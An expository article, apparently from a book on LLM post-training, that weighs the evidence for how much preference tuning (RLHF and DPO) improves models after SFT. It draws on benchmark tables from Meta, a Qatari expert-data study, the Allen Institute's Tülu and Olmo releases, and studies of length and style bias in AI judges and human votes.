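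Meta charted the win rates of its successive SFT and RLHF versions against ChatGPT on helpfulness and safety. In one version of the chart, Meta's own reward models score the answers. RLHF trains a model to raise this kind of score, so the score would rise even if the later rounds were overoptimizing. Meta checked its reward models against human annotations and found them well calibrated overall, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring answer about as often as the scores implied. However, a reward model that is well calibrated overall can still give the wrong scores to unusual answers that a later round of training produces.

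GPT-4 also judged the models, with the answers shown in random order. The lead over ChatGPT was smaller by this measure, though the final version still won more than 60% of the time. Because GPT-4 had no part in Meta's reward models, its judgments are better evidence than the reward models' scores that the final model was good. They don't show how much RLHF contributed, because a win over ChatGPT also reflects Meta's pretraining and SFT.

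### Expert judgments in Qatar

In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that answers ethical, legal and religious questions in keeping with Islamic scholarly traditions. They defined a good answer as one that draws on those traditions where relevant, separates consensus from minority views, and doesn't prescribe one course of action where the traditions leave a choice. Seven experts in three teams worked on the data for about a year. They put questions to three language models side by side and kept those that at least one model answered unacceptably.

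For each of these questions, the experts wrote an answer, edited a model's answer or accepted one unchanged, which produced 2,782 SFT examples. They then paired good answers with the ones they had rejected, creating 5,386 preference pairs without a separate round of labeling.

The team trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model based on Google's Gemma 3. All three went through SFT on about 2.9 million general examples and then DPO on about 190,000 general preference pairs. The Baseline was trained only on this general data, "SFT-Only" was also trained on the experts' examples during SFT, and "SFT+DPO" was trained on the experts' examples and preference pairs as well as the general data.

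Despite its name, the "SFT-Only" model went through the whole general DPO stage, as did the Baseline. The study therefore tests whether extra preference pairs, under 3% of the total, improve a DPO stage that takes place anyway. To measure the effect of the stage itself, the team would have needed a fourth version without any DPO.

For the test, the three team leads each wrote 50 new questions, and all three judged every comparison. They saw the two answers in random order, without model names, and could also call a tie or fail both.

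| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Tie | Both fail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline vs. SFT-Only | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% | below .001 |
| Baseline vs. SFT+DPO | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% | below .001 |
| SFT-Only vs. SFT+DPO | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% | .166 |

If we leave out ties and double failures, the judges chose SFT-Only over the Baseline 78% of the time, even though the experts' examples made up only about 0.1% of the SFT data. The preference pairs added much less. By the same count, SFT+DPO won 57% of judgments against SFT-Only and 78% against the Baseline.

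A p-value of .166 means that if the two models were equally good, chance would give SFT+DPO a lead at least this large about one time in six. The team used a one-sided test, which does not allow for the possibility that the preference pairs made the model worse. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. But the test also had little power. The researchers took the majority of three verdicts on each of the 150 questions, and about a quarter of the questions had no majority. That left at most 112, some of them ties. If the preference pairs really led the model to win 57% of the questions with a clear winner, a study would need about 290 such questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. The result is therefore compatible with either no gain or a worthwhile one.

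The judges also barely agreed on which questions showed a difference. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several judges, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was a low 0.183 for the Baseline against SFT-Only, and 0.036 for SFT-Only against SFT+DPO. At 0.036, knowing one expert's verdict on a question barely helps predict another's. The InstructGPT labelers' 73% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45, if we treat each choice as between two equally likely options.

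Overall preferences also differed by judge. One team lead favored SFT+DPO by 37.3% to 24.0%, the only statistically significant difference. Another favored it by 36.7% to 28.0%. The third had almost no preference, at 10.0% to 10.7%, and called half of the comparisons ties.

Sencar and colleagues suggest that preference training made the model worse on some questions. Both models failed in 18.8% of judgments comparing SFT+DPO with the Baseline, and in 14.4% of those comparing SFT-Only with the Baseline. For two of the judges, SFT-Only gave adequate answers to most of the questions on which SFT+DPO and the Baseline both failed. However, the judges' verdicts varied so much that inconsistent grading could produce the same pattern.

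The evidence for a gain from the SFT examples is stronger, since all three judges saw it, but still limited. The judges had helped define the framework, supervised the training data and written the test questions. They could recognize the answers they wanted, and their verdicts show that the model moved toward their standard, but other scholars might have a different one. The models trained on expert data also wrote more than twice as many words as the Baseline, which could have influenced the judges. Length can't explain the result between SFT-Only and SFT+DPO, which averaged 340 and 335 words.

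### Why the early gains were larger

InstructGPT's 73% and the 57% in Qatar measure the effects of different additions. OpenAI compared a model that had been through a preference stage with one that hadn't, whereas Sencar and colleagues added a small set of pairs to a stage that already had 190,000. The Qatar gain would probably be smaller even if preference tuning were as valuable in 2026 as it was in 2022. Other differences between the studies also affect what a team should expect today.

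OpenAI's SFT model was weak by current standards. It learned from 13,000 prompts, most of them invented and most with answers of about a sentence, while the Qatar models learned from millions of examples. A weak supervised model leaves RLHF many obvious faults to correct, such as answers that are too short to be useful. But according to the theory in the previous section, RLHF should gain more from a better checkpoint, because it produces more good answers for judges to pick out. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task, and none of these studies varied SFT quality while keeping the preference data fixed.

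The preference data also differed in how much the models could learn from them. OpenAI's labelers ranked answers to kinds of customer prompts that were rare in the SFT data. Most of the answers came from OpenAI's own supervised models, so the rankings covered mistakes those models made. In the Qatar data, every question in the preference pairs had already appeared in the SFT examples. Experts wrote or edited the chosen answer in 91% of pairs, and the model had usually just trained on that answer. The new information was mainly in the rejected answers, but many of those came from other models, whose mistakes the 4-billion-parameter model may not have shared.

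The gain seems more likely to have been small because the new pairs repeated known answers next to other models' errors than because they were such a small part of the DPO data. The experts' examples were a far smaller part of the SFT data, yet had a large effect. Confirming this explanation would require a test with fresh questions and the model's own mistakes.

The tests also asked for different kinds of judgment. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing, for which a fuller and better-organized answer is visibly better. The experts in Qatar looked first at factual correctness and then at fidelity to a scholarly framework, and were instructed to call a tie when the differences were minor or stylistic. Under those rules, preference tuning could improve fluency and presentation considerably without scoring much better. The InstructGPT result is the closer guide for a general writing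 assistant, while the Qatar result is more useful for a model meant to follow a specialist body of knowledge. In Qatar, the experts' written answers accounted for most of the improvement.

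## Scores after each stage in openly documented training pipelines

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the checkpoints needed to measure what preference tuning changes. For its Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models, it released the weights after SFT, after preference tuning with DPO, and after a final round of reinforcement learning, and it ran the same automatic benchmarks on each. The scores cover eleven models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and skills that the human comparisons barely tested, such as programming and competition mathematics.

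### What a before-and-after score includes

As with InstructGPT, the preference stage brings in new data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists about 939,000 prompts for SFT and about 425,000 for DPO. The DPO figure is lower than the million preference pairs in Lambert's later book. About a quarter of the DPO prompts came from two collections that were not in the SFT mix. The larger collection consists of requests with exact constraints, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, so gains on such requests could come partly from extra training on them.

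In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) also tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO and used benchmark scores to pick the best checkpoints. Part of the best run's lead is usually luck. But the team picked the SFT checkpoint in much the same way, so luck inflates both scores, and the measured gain from DPO could be too large or too small.

To check whether Tülu 3's gains extended beyond the benchmarks used in development, Lambert and colleagues set aside a second group of benchmarks and didn't look at those scores while developing the models. For each of five skills, they compared one familiar benchmark with one unseen benchmark. DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average by 3.4 points on the familiar benchmarks and 2.0 on the unseen ones. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 2.4 and 3.4 points respectively, so the improvement didn't come only from tuning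 to the familiar benchmarks.

The results for individual skills are less reassuring, because gains on the familiar tests did not match gains on the unseen ones. On MATH, a set of competition problems, DPO raised the two models' scores by 10.5 and 8.6 points. On the unseen DeepMind Mathematics test, which covers 56 categories of problems, the smaller model gained 0.7 points and the larger one lost 0.3. Much of the MATH gain may therefore be specific to that kind of problem or to the test's answer format. In coding, the 70-billion-parameter model lost half a point on the familiar test but rose from 12.2% to 23.0% on the unseen one, which has only 148 tasks. That increase accounts for about two thirds of the model's total gain on unseen tests.

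### Olmo 3 Think

Olmo 3 Think is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Its makers trained it on about 2.3 million SFT examples, then tuned it on preference pairs drawn from a pool of 200,000.

The table shows every benchmark in the suite except safety. In AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of a reference model, with a correction for length. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition. IFEval and IFBench test whether a model's answers meet constraints that a program can check, and IFBench uses constraints that the team held out during development. The last column gives the typical standard deviation across repeated runs of the same test on the same model, where the team reported one.

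| Benchmark | 32B, SFT → DPO | Change | 7B, SFT → DPO | Change | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 → 78.6 | +9.5 | 43.9 → 50.6 | +6.7 | 1.24 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 75.8 → 81.9 | +6.1 | 67.8 → 75.1 | +7.3 | 0.29 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 90.0 → 91.6 | +1.6 | 88.2 → 91.4 | +3.2 | 0.46 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 66.7 → 67.2 | +0.5 | 63.2 → 63.0 | −0.2 | 0.27 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 73.5 → 76.0 | +2.5 | 69.6 → 74.6 | +5.0 | 0.54 |
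| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 → 70.7 | +4.5 | 57.6 → 62.7 | +5.1 | – |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 43.1 → 45.2 | +2.1 | 37.8 → 40.5 | +2.7 | 0.56 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 95.6 → 95.9 | +0.3 | 94.4 → 92.4 | −2.0 | 0.25 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 → 74.5 | +4.0 | 57.9 → 60.6 | +2.7 | 0.56 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 88.8 → 89.1 | +0.3 | 84.1 → 83.7 | −0.4 | 0.39 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 85.9 → 87.8 | +1.9 | 77.2 → 79.1 | +1.9 | 0.43 |
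| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 → 85.2 | −0.1 | 74.9 → 74.8 | −0.1 | 0.22 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 55.7 → 57.6 | +1.9 | 45.8 → 48.6 | +2.8 | 1.48 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 → 37.0 | +3.9 | 20.8 → 24.7 | +3.9 | 0.16 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 → 80.6 | −3.3 | 77.9 → 75.9 | −2.0 | 0.88 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 37.0 → 34.4 | −2.6 | 30.0 → 28.3 | −1.7 | – |

The average gain is about 2 points at both sizes. This is small, though the SFT checkpoints were already strong, and continued SFT on the chosen answers made a development version of the 7B model worse.

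Both scores in a comparison are noisy, so the difference between two single runs varies about 1.4 times as much as one run does. That is 1.8 points for AlpacaEval, 1.2 for IFEval and 2.1 for GPQA. By that standard, the 32B model's chat gain is far too large to be chance, but its GPQA gain could easily be chance. The 7B scores are steadier because each is an average of three runs, and the 7B model's GPQA gain is a bit more than twice the expected variation. The coding gains on LiveCodeBench are many times the noise at both sizes.

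The loss on exact instructions is harder to interpret. The 32B model's IFEval score fell by 3.3 points, more than twice the expected variation, but a separate summary by Ettinger and colleagues shows it falling only 1.4 points, from 83.7 to 82.3. They don't explain the discrepancy. The 7B model's score also fell, and IFBench scores fell at both sizes, so DPO probably somewhat weakened the models' ability to follow exact instructions.

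These deviations come from repeating the test on a finished model. They don't include variation from the training run, which could produce a slightly different model with another random seed, or from the choice of test questions. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the 32B model's 4.5-point gain on AIME 2025 means it solved 1.4 more problems on average. The mathematics result is more convincing because scores rose on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OMEGA at both model sizes.

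The preference pairs may explain part of the pattern. On AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, the large Qwen model that wrote the chosen answers scores about 55 points above the small one that wrote the rejected answers. The gap is only 25 points on IFEval, so the pairs provided a weaker training signal for following exact instructions. But a large gap doesn't guarantee a gain, since DPO changed almost nothing on BigBenchHard, where the gap is nearly 50 points.

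### Olmo 3 Instruct

The Instruct models answer directly, without a chain of thought. DPO changed them much more:

| Benchmark | 32B, SFT → DPO | Change | 7B, SFT → DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 → 69.7 | +27.5 | 21.8 → 43.3 | +21.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 → 23.3 | +15.1 | 7.2 → 20.4 | +13.2 |
| MATH | 74.4 → 86.6 | +12.2 | 65.1 → 79.6 | +14.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 30.6 → 51.1 | +20.5 | 18.0 → 28.4 | +10.4 |
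| BigBenchHard | 69.0 → 82.1 | +13.1 | 51.0 → 69.3 | +18.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.4 → 49.6 | +14.2 | 20.0 → 18.8 | −1.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 80.8 → 85.7 | +4.9 | 69.8 → 72.9 | +3.1 |
| MMLU | 79.0 → 81.9 | +2.9 | 67.1 → 69.1 | +2.0 |
| GPQA | 41.3 → 47.9 | +6.6 | 30.0 → 37.9 | +7.9 |
| PopQA | 23.7 → 28.5 | +4.8 | 16.5 → 20.7 | +4.2 |
| IFEval | 87.7 → 87.3 | −0.4 | 81.7 → 82.0 | +0.3 |
| IFBench | 29.7 → 36.3 | +6.6 | 27.4 → 29.3 | +1.9 |

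The Instruct models also learned to call outside tools, such as a search engine. DPO added only 1.6 points at 32B and 0.7 at 7B on a general test of function calling, where the model has to pick the right function and fill in its arguments. It added 3 to 6 points on questions that the model answers using search.

The rise in mathematics scores after DPO reflects recovered performance rather than newly learned mathematics. The team started the Instruct models' SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint, which scores 66.2 on AIME 2025 at 32B. Further SFT on direct answers lowered this to 8.2. The model presumably kept its mathematical knowledge but had learned to answer without working at length. DPO then recovered part of the loss, perhaps by favoring answers with more steps written out. Ettinger and colleagues found that limiting length in the preference data lowered AIME and MATH scores, which fits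 this explanation. A different SFT stage might have avoided some of the loss, and DPO would then have looked less valuable.

As the team increased the number of preference pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data either didn't help or made the model worse. AIME 2024 scores were still improving when the other two began to fall, so the best amount of data depended on the benchmark. Adding more coding prompts lowered the coding scores. A team budgeting for this stage should plan to train on several subsets of the data and test each result.

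The choice of pairs mattered even more. Starting from one 7B development checkpoint with an average of 51.9 over nine benchmarks, the team tried different preference datasets:

| Preference data | Average after DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The older OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 | +3.6 |
| New pairs from better models, with GPT-4.1 as judge | 55.4 | +3.5 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | +4.4 |
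| The same, with the worst answer always the rejected one | 57.4 | +5.5 |
| Pairs from a large and a small Qwen model | 57.6 | +5.7 |
| Qwen pairs and improved GPT-judged pairs together | 60.4 | +8.5 |

Better answers and a better judge did not improve scores on their own. The team suspects that nearly all the models in the new pool were so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. Scores rose when the team used deliberately worse rejected answers, as one would expect if DPO learns from the contrast. However, about two thirds of the last gain came from one benchmark, BigBenchHard, which rose from 49.5 with the Qwen pairs to 66.9 with the combined data.

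For the same SFT checkpoint, the measured gain from preference tuning ranged from 3.5 to 8.5 points. A team that sees little improvement from one DPO run on an ordinary dataset has learned something about that dataset but little about DPO in general.

### Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 by model size

Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. OLMo 2 applies nearly the same recipe to the institute's own base models, as Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) describe in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. For OLMo 2's preference data, the team collected answers from 20 models and from development versions of its own SFT models. GPT-4o rated each answer for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The team used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen response and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

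The table shows how many points DPO added or removed. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. A dash means the team didn't report the benchmark for that model.

| Benchmark | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | Tülu 3 405B | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | +21.1 | +23.3 | +19.4 | +7.1 | +17.7 | +26.8 | +27.2 |
| IFEval | +8.3 | +0.5 | +2.6 | +16.6 | +6.1 | +11.6 | +11.4 |
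| GSM8K | +8.1 | +2.4 | +0.6 | +6.9 | +8.0 | +6.0 | +7.3 |
| MATH | +10.5 | +8.6 | −3.5 | +0.9 | +5.0 | +5.7 | +10.9 |
| HumanEval | −2.3 | −0.5 | +1.5 | – | – | – | – |
| TruthfulQA | +9.3 | +12.2 | – | +4.3 | +7.4 | +6.8 | +12.2 |
| MMLU | +2.8 | +4.4 | +2.2 | +3.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| PopQA | 0.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| BigBenchHard | −1.0 | +2.2 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
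| Average of the six benchmarks other than AlpacaEval that all seven models took | +4.8 | +2.6 | +0.4 | +4.6 | +3.4 | +4.1 | +5.5 |

The bottom row excludes AlpacaEval because its gains are so large that they would obscure the rest. The remaining gains show no consistent effect of model size. In Tülu 3, the benefit shrinks as the models get larger and almost disappears at 405 billion parameters, while in OLMo 2 the largest model gains the most.

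The gains from DPO are more closely related to a model's scores before DPO than to its number of parameters. After SFT, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 both scored about 77% on GSM8K, 73% on IFEval and 34% on MATH. DPO then raised their scores by similar amounts on all three benchmarks. The two larger Tülu 3 models already scored above 90% on GSM8K before DPO, so they had little room to improve on it.

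A low score before DPO doesn't guarantee a large gain from it. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored only 13.2% on MATH before DPO and gained less than a point. Perhaps so small a model had few good answers for DPO to make more frequent. But RLVR then raised its score to 20.7%, so the model was capable of some improvement that the preference pairs didn't produce. Similarly, DPO lowered the largest Tülu 3 model's MATH score from 63.4% to 59.9%, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3%.

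### Which skills gain

Preference tuning improves chat scores most reliably. AlpacaEval scores rose for all eleven models, by 6.7 to 27.5 points. AlpacaEval is also the test that most closely matches the preference data, because in both a language model judges which answer is better, and such judges have biases. A team that mainly wants pleasing conversation can expect an improvement, but should confirm it with human evaluators.

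Scores on the MATH benchmark rose for nine of the eleven models, though Tülu 3's results on the unseen test give reason to doubt how far the gain generalizes. Coding scores changed less predictably. LiveCodeBench scores rose for three of the four Olmo 3 models and fell slightly for the fourth, while HumanEval scores fell slightly for two of the three Tülu 3 models.

Knowledge scores change least, as one would expect from training on which answer is better. MMLU scores changed by between −0.3 and +4.4 points. PopQA scores were flat or slightly down for most of the older models but rose by about 4 points for all four Olmo 3 models. The Olmo 3 team gave credit to any response that contained the right answer, so a model that mentions more possibilities may score higher without knowing more.

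On IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions, preference tuning mainly helped models with lower scores after SFT. The five models that scored below 73% after SFT gained between 6 and 17 points, while the six that scored above 77% changed by between −3.3 and +2.6 points. SFT data aimed at this skill can apparently achieve most of what DPO would, leaving the preference stage to add little or do slight harm.

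All this evidence comes from one institute, whose recipes build on each other, so consistent results across the eleven models are weaker support than eleven separate studies would be. The evidence concerns DPO with synthetic preference data, in which language models wrote and judged most of the answers. It therefore provides little evidence about RLHF with human labels.

### When later training removes the gain

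A gain after DPO may not survive to the finished model. Here are AlpacaEval and two other scores for Olmo 3 Think at 32 billion parameters, after each stage:

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2 | PopQA | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.1 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| DPO | 78.6 | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 750 steps (Olmo 3) | 74.2 | 31.9 | 47.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps (Olmo 3.1) | 69.1 | 30.9 | 68.1 |

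By the end, the chat score is back at its SFT value and factual recall is below its own, while exact instruction following has nearly doubled. The chat score fell even though about a fifth of the final stage's prompts were general chat, with an AI judge scoring the model's responses. When the team trained on exact instructions alone, chat scores fell as IFEval scores rose. They mixed in other tasks to prevent this, but the much longer run may have brought some of it back.

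Other models kept more of their AlpacaEval gain from DPO during reinforcement learning. The 7B Think model rose from 50.6 to 52.1. The 32B Instruct model fell from 69.7 to 59.8 but stayed well above its SFT score of 42.2. In Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the last stage changed AlpacaEval scores by less than 2 points. OLMo 2 kept a KL penalty during this stage and Olmo 3 dropped it, so the Olmo 3 models could move further from their DPO versions. No one has tested whether this explains the larger drops in Olmo 3.

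DPO may still have helped the 32B Think model, even though its chat score returned to 69.1. Without DPO, reinforcement learning might have pushed that score below the SFT level, and in a test at 7B, the model that went through DPO first ended with the higher average. Most of the coding gain also lasted. LiveCodeBench rose by 7.5 points between SFT and Olmo 3.1, and 6.1 of those points came at the DPO stage.

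## How much of the measured gain is length and style

Preference tuning raised AlpacaEval scores for all eleven of the Allen Institute's models. But AI judges tend to favor long, heavily formatted answers, so a model could score higher just by writing more. Researchers check for this with a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

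Two recent works give raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval scores for SFT models before and after DPO. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs, and also trained one of them on a 7,000-pair set from Argilla. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) covers two models.

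| Experiment | Raw, SFT → DPO | Gain | Length-controlled, SFT → DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 10.2 → 16.8 | +6.6 | 3.7 → 9.4 | +5.6 |
| The same model, Argilla | 10.2 → 12.2 | +2.0 | 3.7 → 2.9 | −0.8 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 1.2 → 4.7 | +3.5 | 2.4 → 5.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 1.0 → 3.6 | +2.6 | 0.2 → 2.4 | +2.2 |
| *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, first model | 4.7 → 14.8 | +10.1 | 7.5 → 16.0 | +8.5 |
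| The same work, second model | 5.9 → 13.3 | +7.4 | 8.1 → 15.1 | +7.0 |

In five of the six experiments, roughly 80% to 95% of the gain remains. This holds for the last two models even though DPO made their answers 79% and 66% longer. The Argilla run is the exception, but with 805 test prompts, both of its changes are small enough to be due to chance.

DPO can also improve a score while shortening the answers. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), it raised an SFT model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts, from 9.9% to 38.5%, while the average answer shrank from 1,254 tokens to 921. The SFT model's answers may have been needlessly long, in which case shortening them was part of the improvement.

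Length alone therefore explains little of DPO's gain in these experiments. But the correction does not adjust for headings, bold text or tone, and an AI judge still picks the winning responses.

### How the length correction works

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and its baseline model is GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives a probability that the model's answer is better, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

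$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\big(\tfrac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{s}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here *m* is the model under test, *b* the baseline, and σ the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The first term is the model's general advantage. The second depends on the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the typical spread *s* of such differences. The tanh function flattens out, so the thousandth extra word counts for much less than the first. The third term includes γ<sub>x</sub>, the difficulty of instruction *x*, because the baseline is better at some tasks than others.

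After fitting the regression, the method sets the length term to zero, recomputes the win probability for each instruction and averages the results. Suppose a model has a general disadvantage of −0.6 and a length coefficient φ of 0.5, and its answers are one *s* longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the instruction term, the length term adds 0.5 × tanh(1), or about 0.38, so the model wins 45% of the time, compared with 35% at equal length.

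One Mistral model on their leaderboard was tuned with DPO and also picks the best of sixteen sampled answers. Its answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, and correcting for length lowered its win rate from 34.9% to 30.0%. GPT-4's answers were a third shorter than the baseline's, and its win rate rose from 23.6% to 38.1%. The DPO model therefore went from 11 points ahead of GPT-4 to 8 points behind. The largest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF.

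The correction reduces the effect of length but doesn't eliminate it. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. The correction narrowed that range to 41.9–51.6%. It also brought the ranking closer to one from human votes, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07), so the judge had apparently been giving length more weight than people do.

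The same bias can enter the training data. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model tuned on pairs labelled by GPT-4o wrote answers about 200 characters longer than those of a model tuned on pairs where the larger model's answer was always chosen. The researchers think the extra length is why the model tuned on GPT-4o's labels did poorly on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Teams that label pairs with an AI judge should expect some of this bias.

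### When longer answers explained most of the reward

Length explained much more of the gain in some early RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (human judgments of long answers to questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic dialogues). They grouped the answers from before and after PPO by length, in buckets 20 tokens wide, and measured how much the reward model's score rose within each bucket, because a rise there can't come from longer answers.

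They also ran PPO with the reward model replaced by a formula that rewards only closeness to a target length. In a third test, they sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. AI judges compared the results with ordinary SFT answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT → PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
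| Win rate over SFT, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, PPO with length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the reward gain came from longer answers. This estimate is rough because PPO's answers were so much longer than the SFT model's that few length buckets contained many of both. But the length-only reward supports it, since it matched the learned reward model on all three datasets without any information about content.

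Even with a length-only reward, length doesn't explain the whole gain. On WebGPT, the model trained on that reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. When Singhal and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the length-only model wrote still longer answers but won only 53%. They suspect that the penalty prevents padding and repetition, so the model lengthens its answers with more description instead.

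The reward models were poor, and PPO can't teach preferences that a reward model hasn't learned. The WebGPT reward model predicted held-out human choices 61.5% of the time. After the team balanced the training data so that longer answers no longer won more often, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The experiment supports testing a reward model against a length-only rule before paying for reinforcement learning, but its results are a poor estimate of what a team with better preference data would gain.

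### Formatting and vocabulary in human votes

People also respond to form. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They added style differences to a Bradley-Terry model, much as the AlpacaEval correction does with length. Adjusting for formatting, length, vocabulary and sentence structure together moved 36 of the 116 models at least ten places in the ranking, and the heavily formatted gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places.

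The method comes from Chatbot Arena, a larger voting site. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adjusted the site's ranking for length, headings, lists and bold text, and Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The adjusted ranking has been the site's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). Developers had an incentive to tune for the votes. In April 2025, the site's operator said that the experimental Llama 4 model Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

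Both leaderboards compare finished models, so neither measures what preference tuning adds to SFT, but their coefficients give a sense of how much length and style could matter. In the French data, a lead of one standard deviation in bold text is associated with 11% higher odds of winning. The same lead is associated with 8% higher odds for length and 17% for vocabulary variety. Multiplying these odds together, a model with all three leads would win 58% of the votes against an equally good opponent. Chatbot Arena's four coefficients, of which length is by far the largest, also combine to give 58%.

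InstructGPT beat its SFT model 73% of the time. A style lead of this size would account for less than half of that 23-point margin over 50%. However, RLHF may have shifted style by more than one standard deviation, and OpenAI's labelers may have cared about style more or less than these voters did. If a paper claims a win rate of only 55% or 58%, better formatting and longer answers could account for the whole margin over 50%.

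### What AI judges reward

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) altered one model's answers to test what lowers a score on Arena-Hard. Making one important fact in each answer wrong cut the score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible cut it by 63%, although the model that rewrote them was told to keep every factual claim. Making the tone sarcastic cut it by 96%.

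They also asked four AI judges for an overall verdict and separate ones on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the models, the overall verdict had a correlation of 0.999 with style and 0.88 with correctness. The first figure may overstate how much style influenced the overall verdict, because each judge gave all its verdicts together and could have decided which answer it liked before scoring style.

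Their comparison of models before and after DPO matters more for a team deciding whether to add preference tuning after SFT. They compared three Llama-3-8B models, each trained on a different SFT dataset, with versions that were also trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. They scored the models on knowledge, instruction following and safety, using nineteen benchmarks with known answers.

| SFT data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard (AI judge) |
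|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

Preference tuning produced large gains in the AI judge's scores, but mostly not on the other benchmarks. The losses on knowledge are probably real, since each score has a margin of error of about half a point, while the changes in instruction following are well within a margin of about 3.5 points. During SFT, by contrast, more data and more varied prompts improved all three measures. Feuer and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from SFT.

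This seems right for the models they tested, but they used one preference dataset and say that another might change the result. The Allen Institute's DPO stages, which used different data, raised MMLU scores for most models, so preference tuning doesn't have to reduce knowledge. The known-answer benchmarks also don't measure qualities such as how easy an explanation is to follow, which an AI judge may be detecting.

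Newer judges still have these biases. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76 in five AI judges, mostly in favor of formatted text over plain prose. Bias from the order of the answers was at most 0.04, so the common precaution of swapping that order addresses the smaller problem. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve biases and found that even strong judges were highly susceptible to several.

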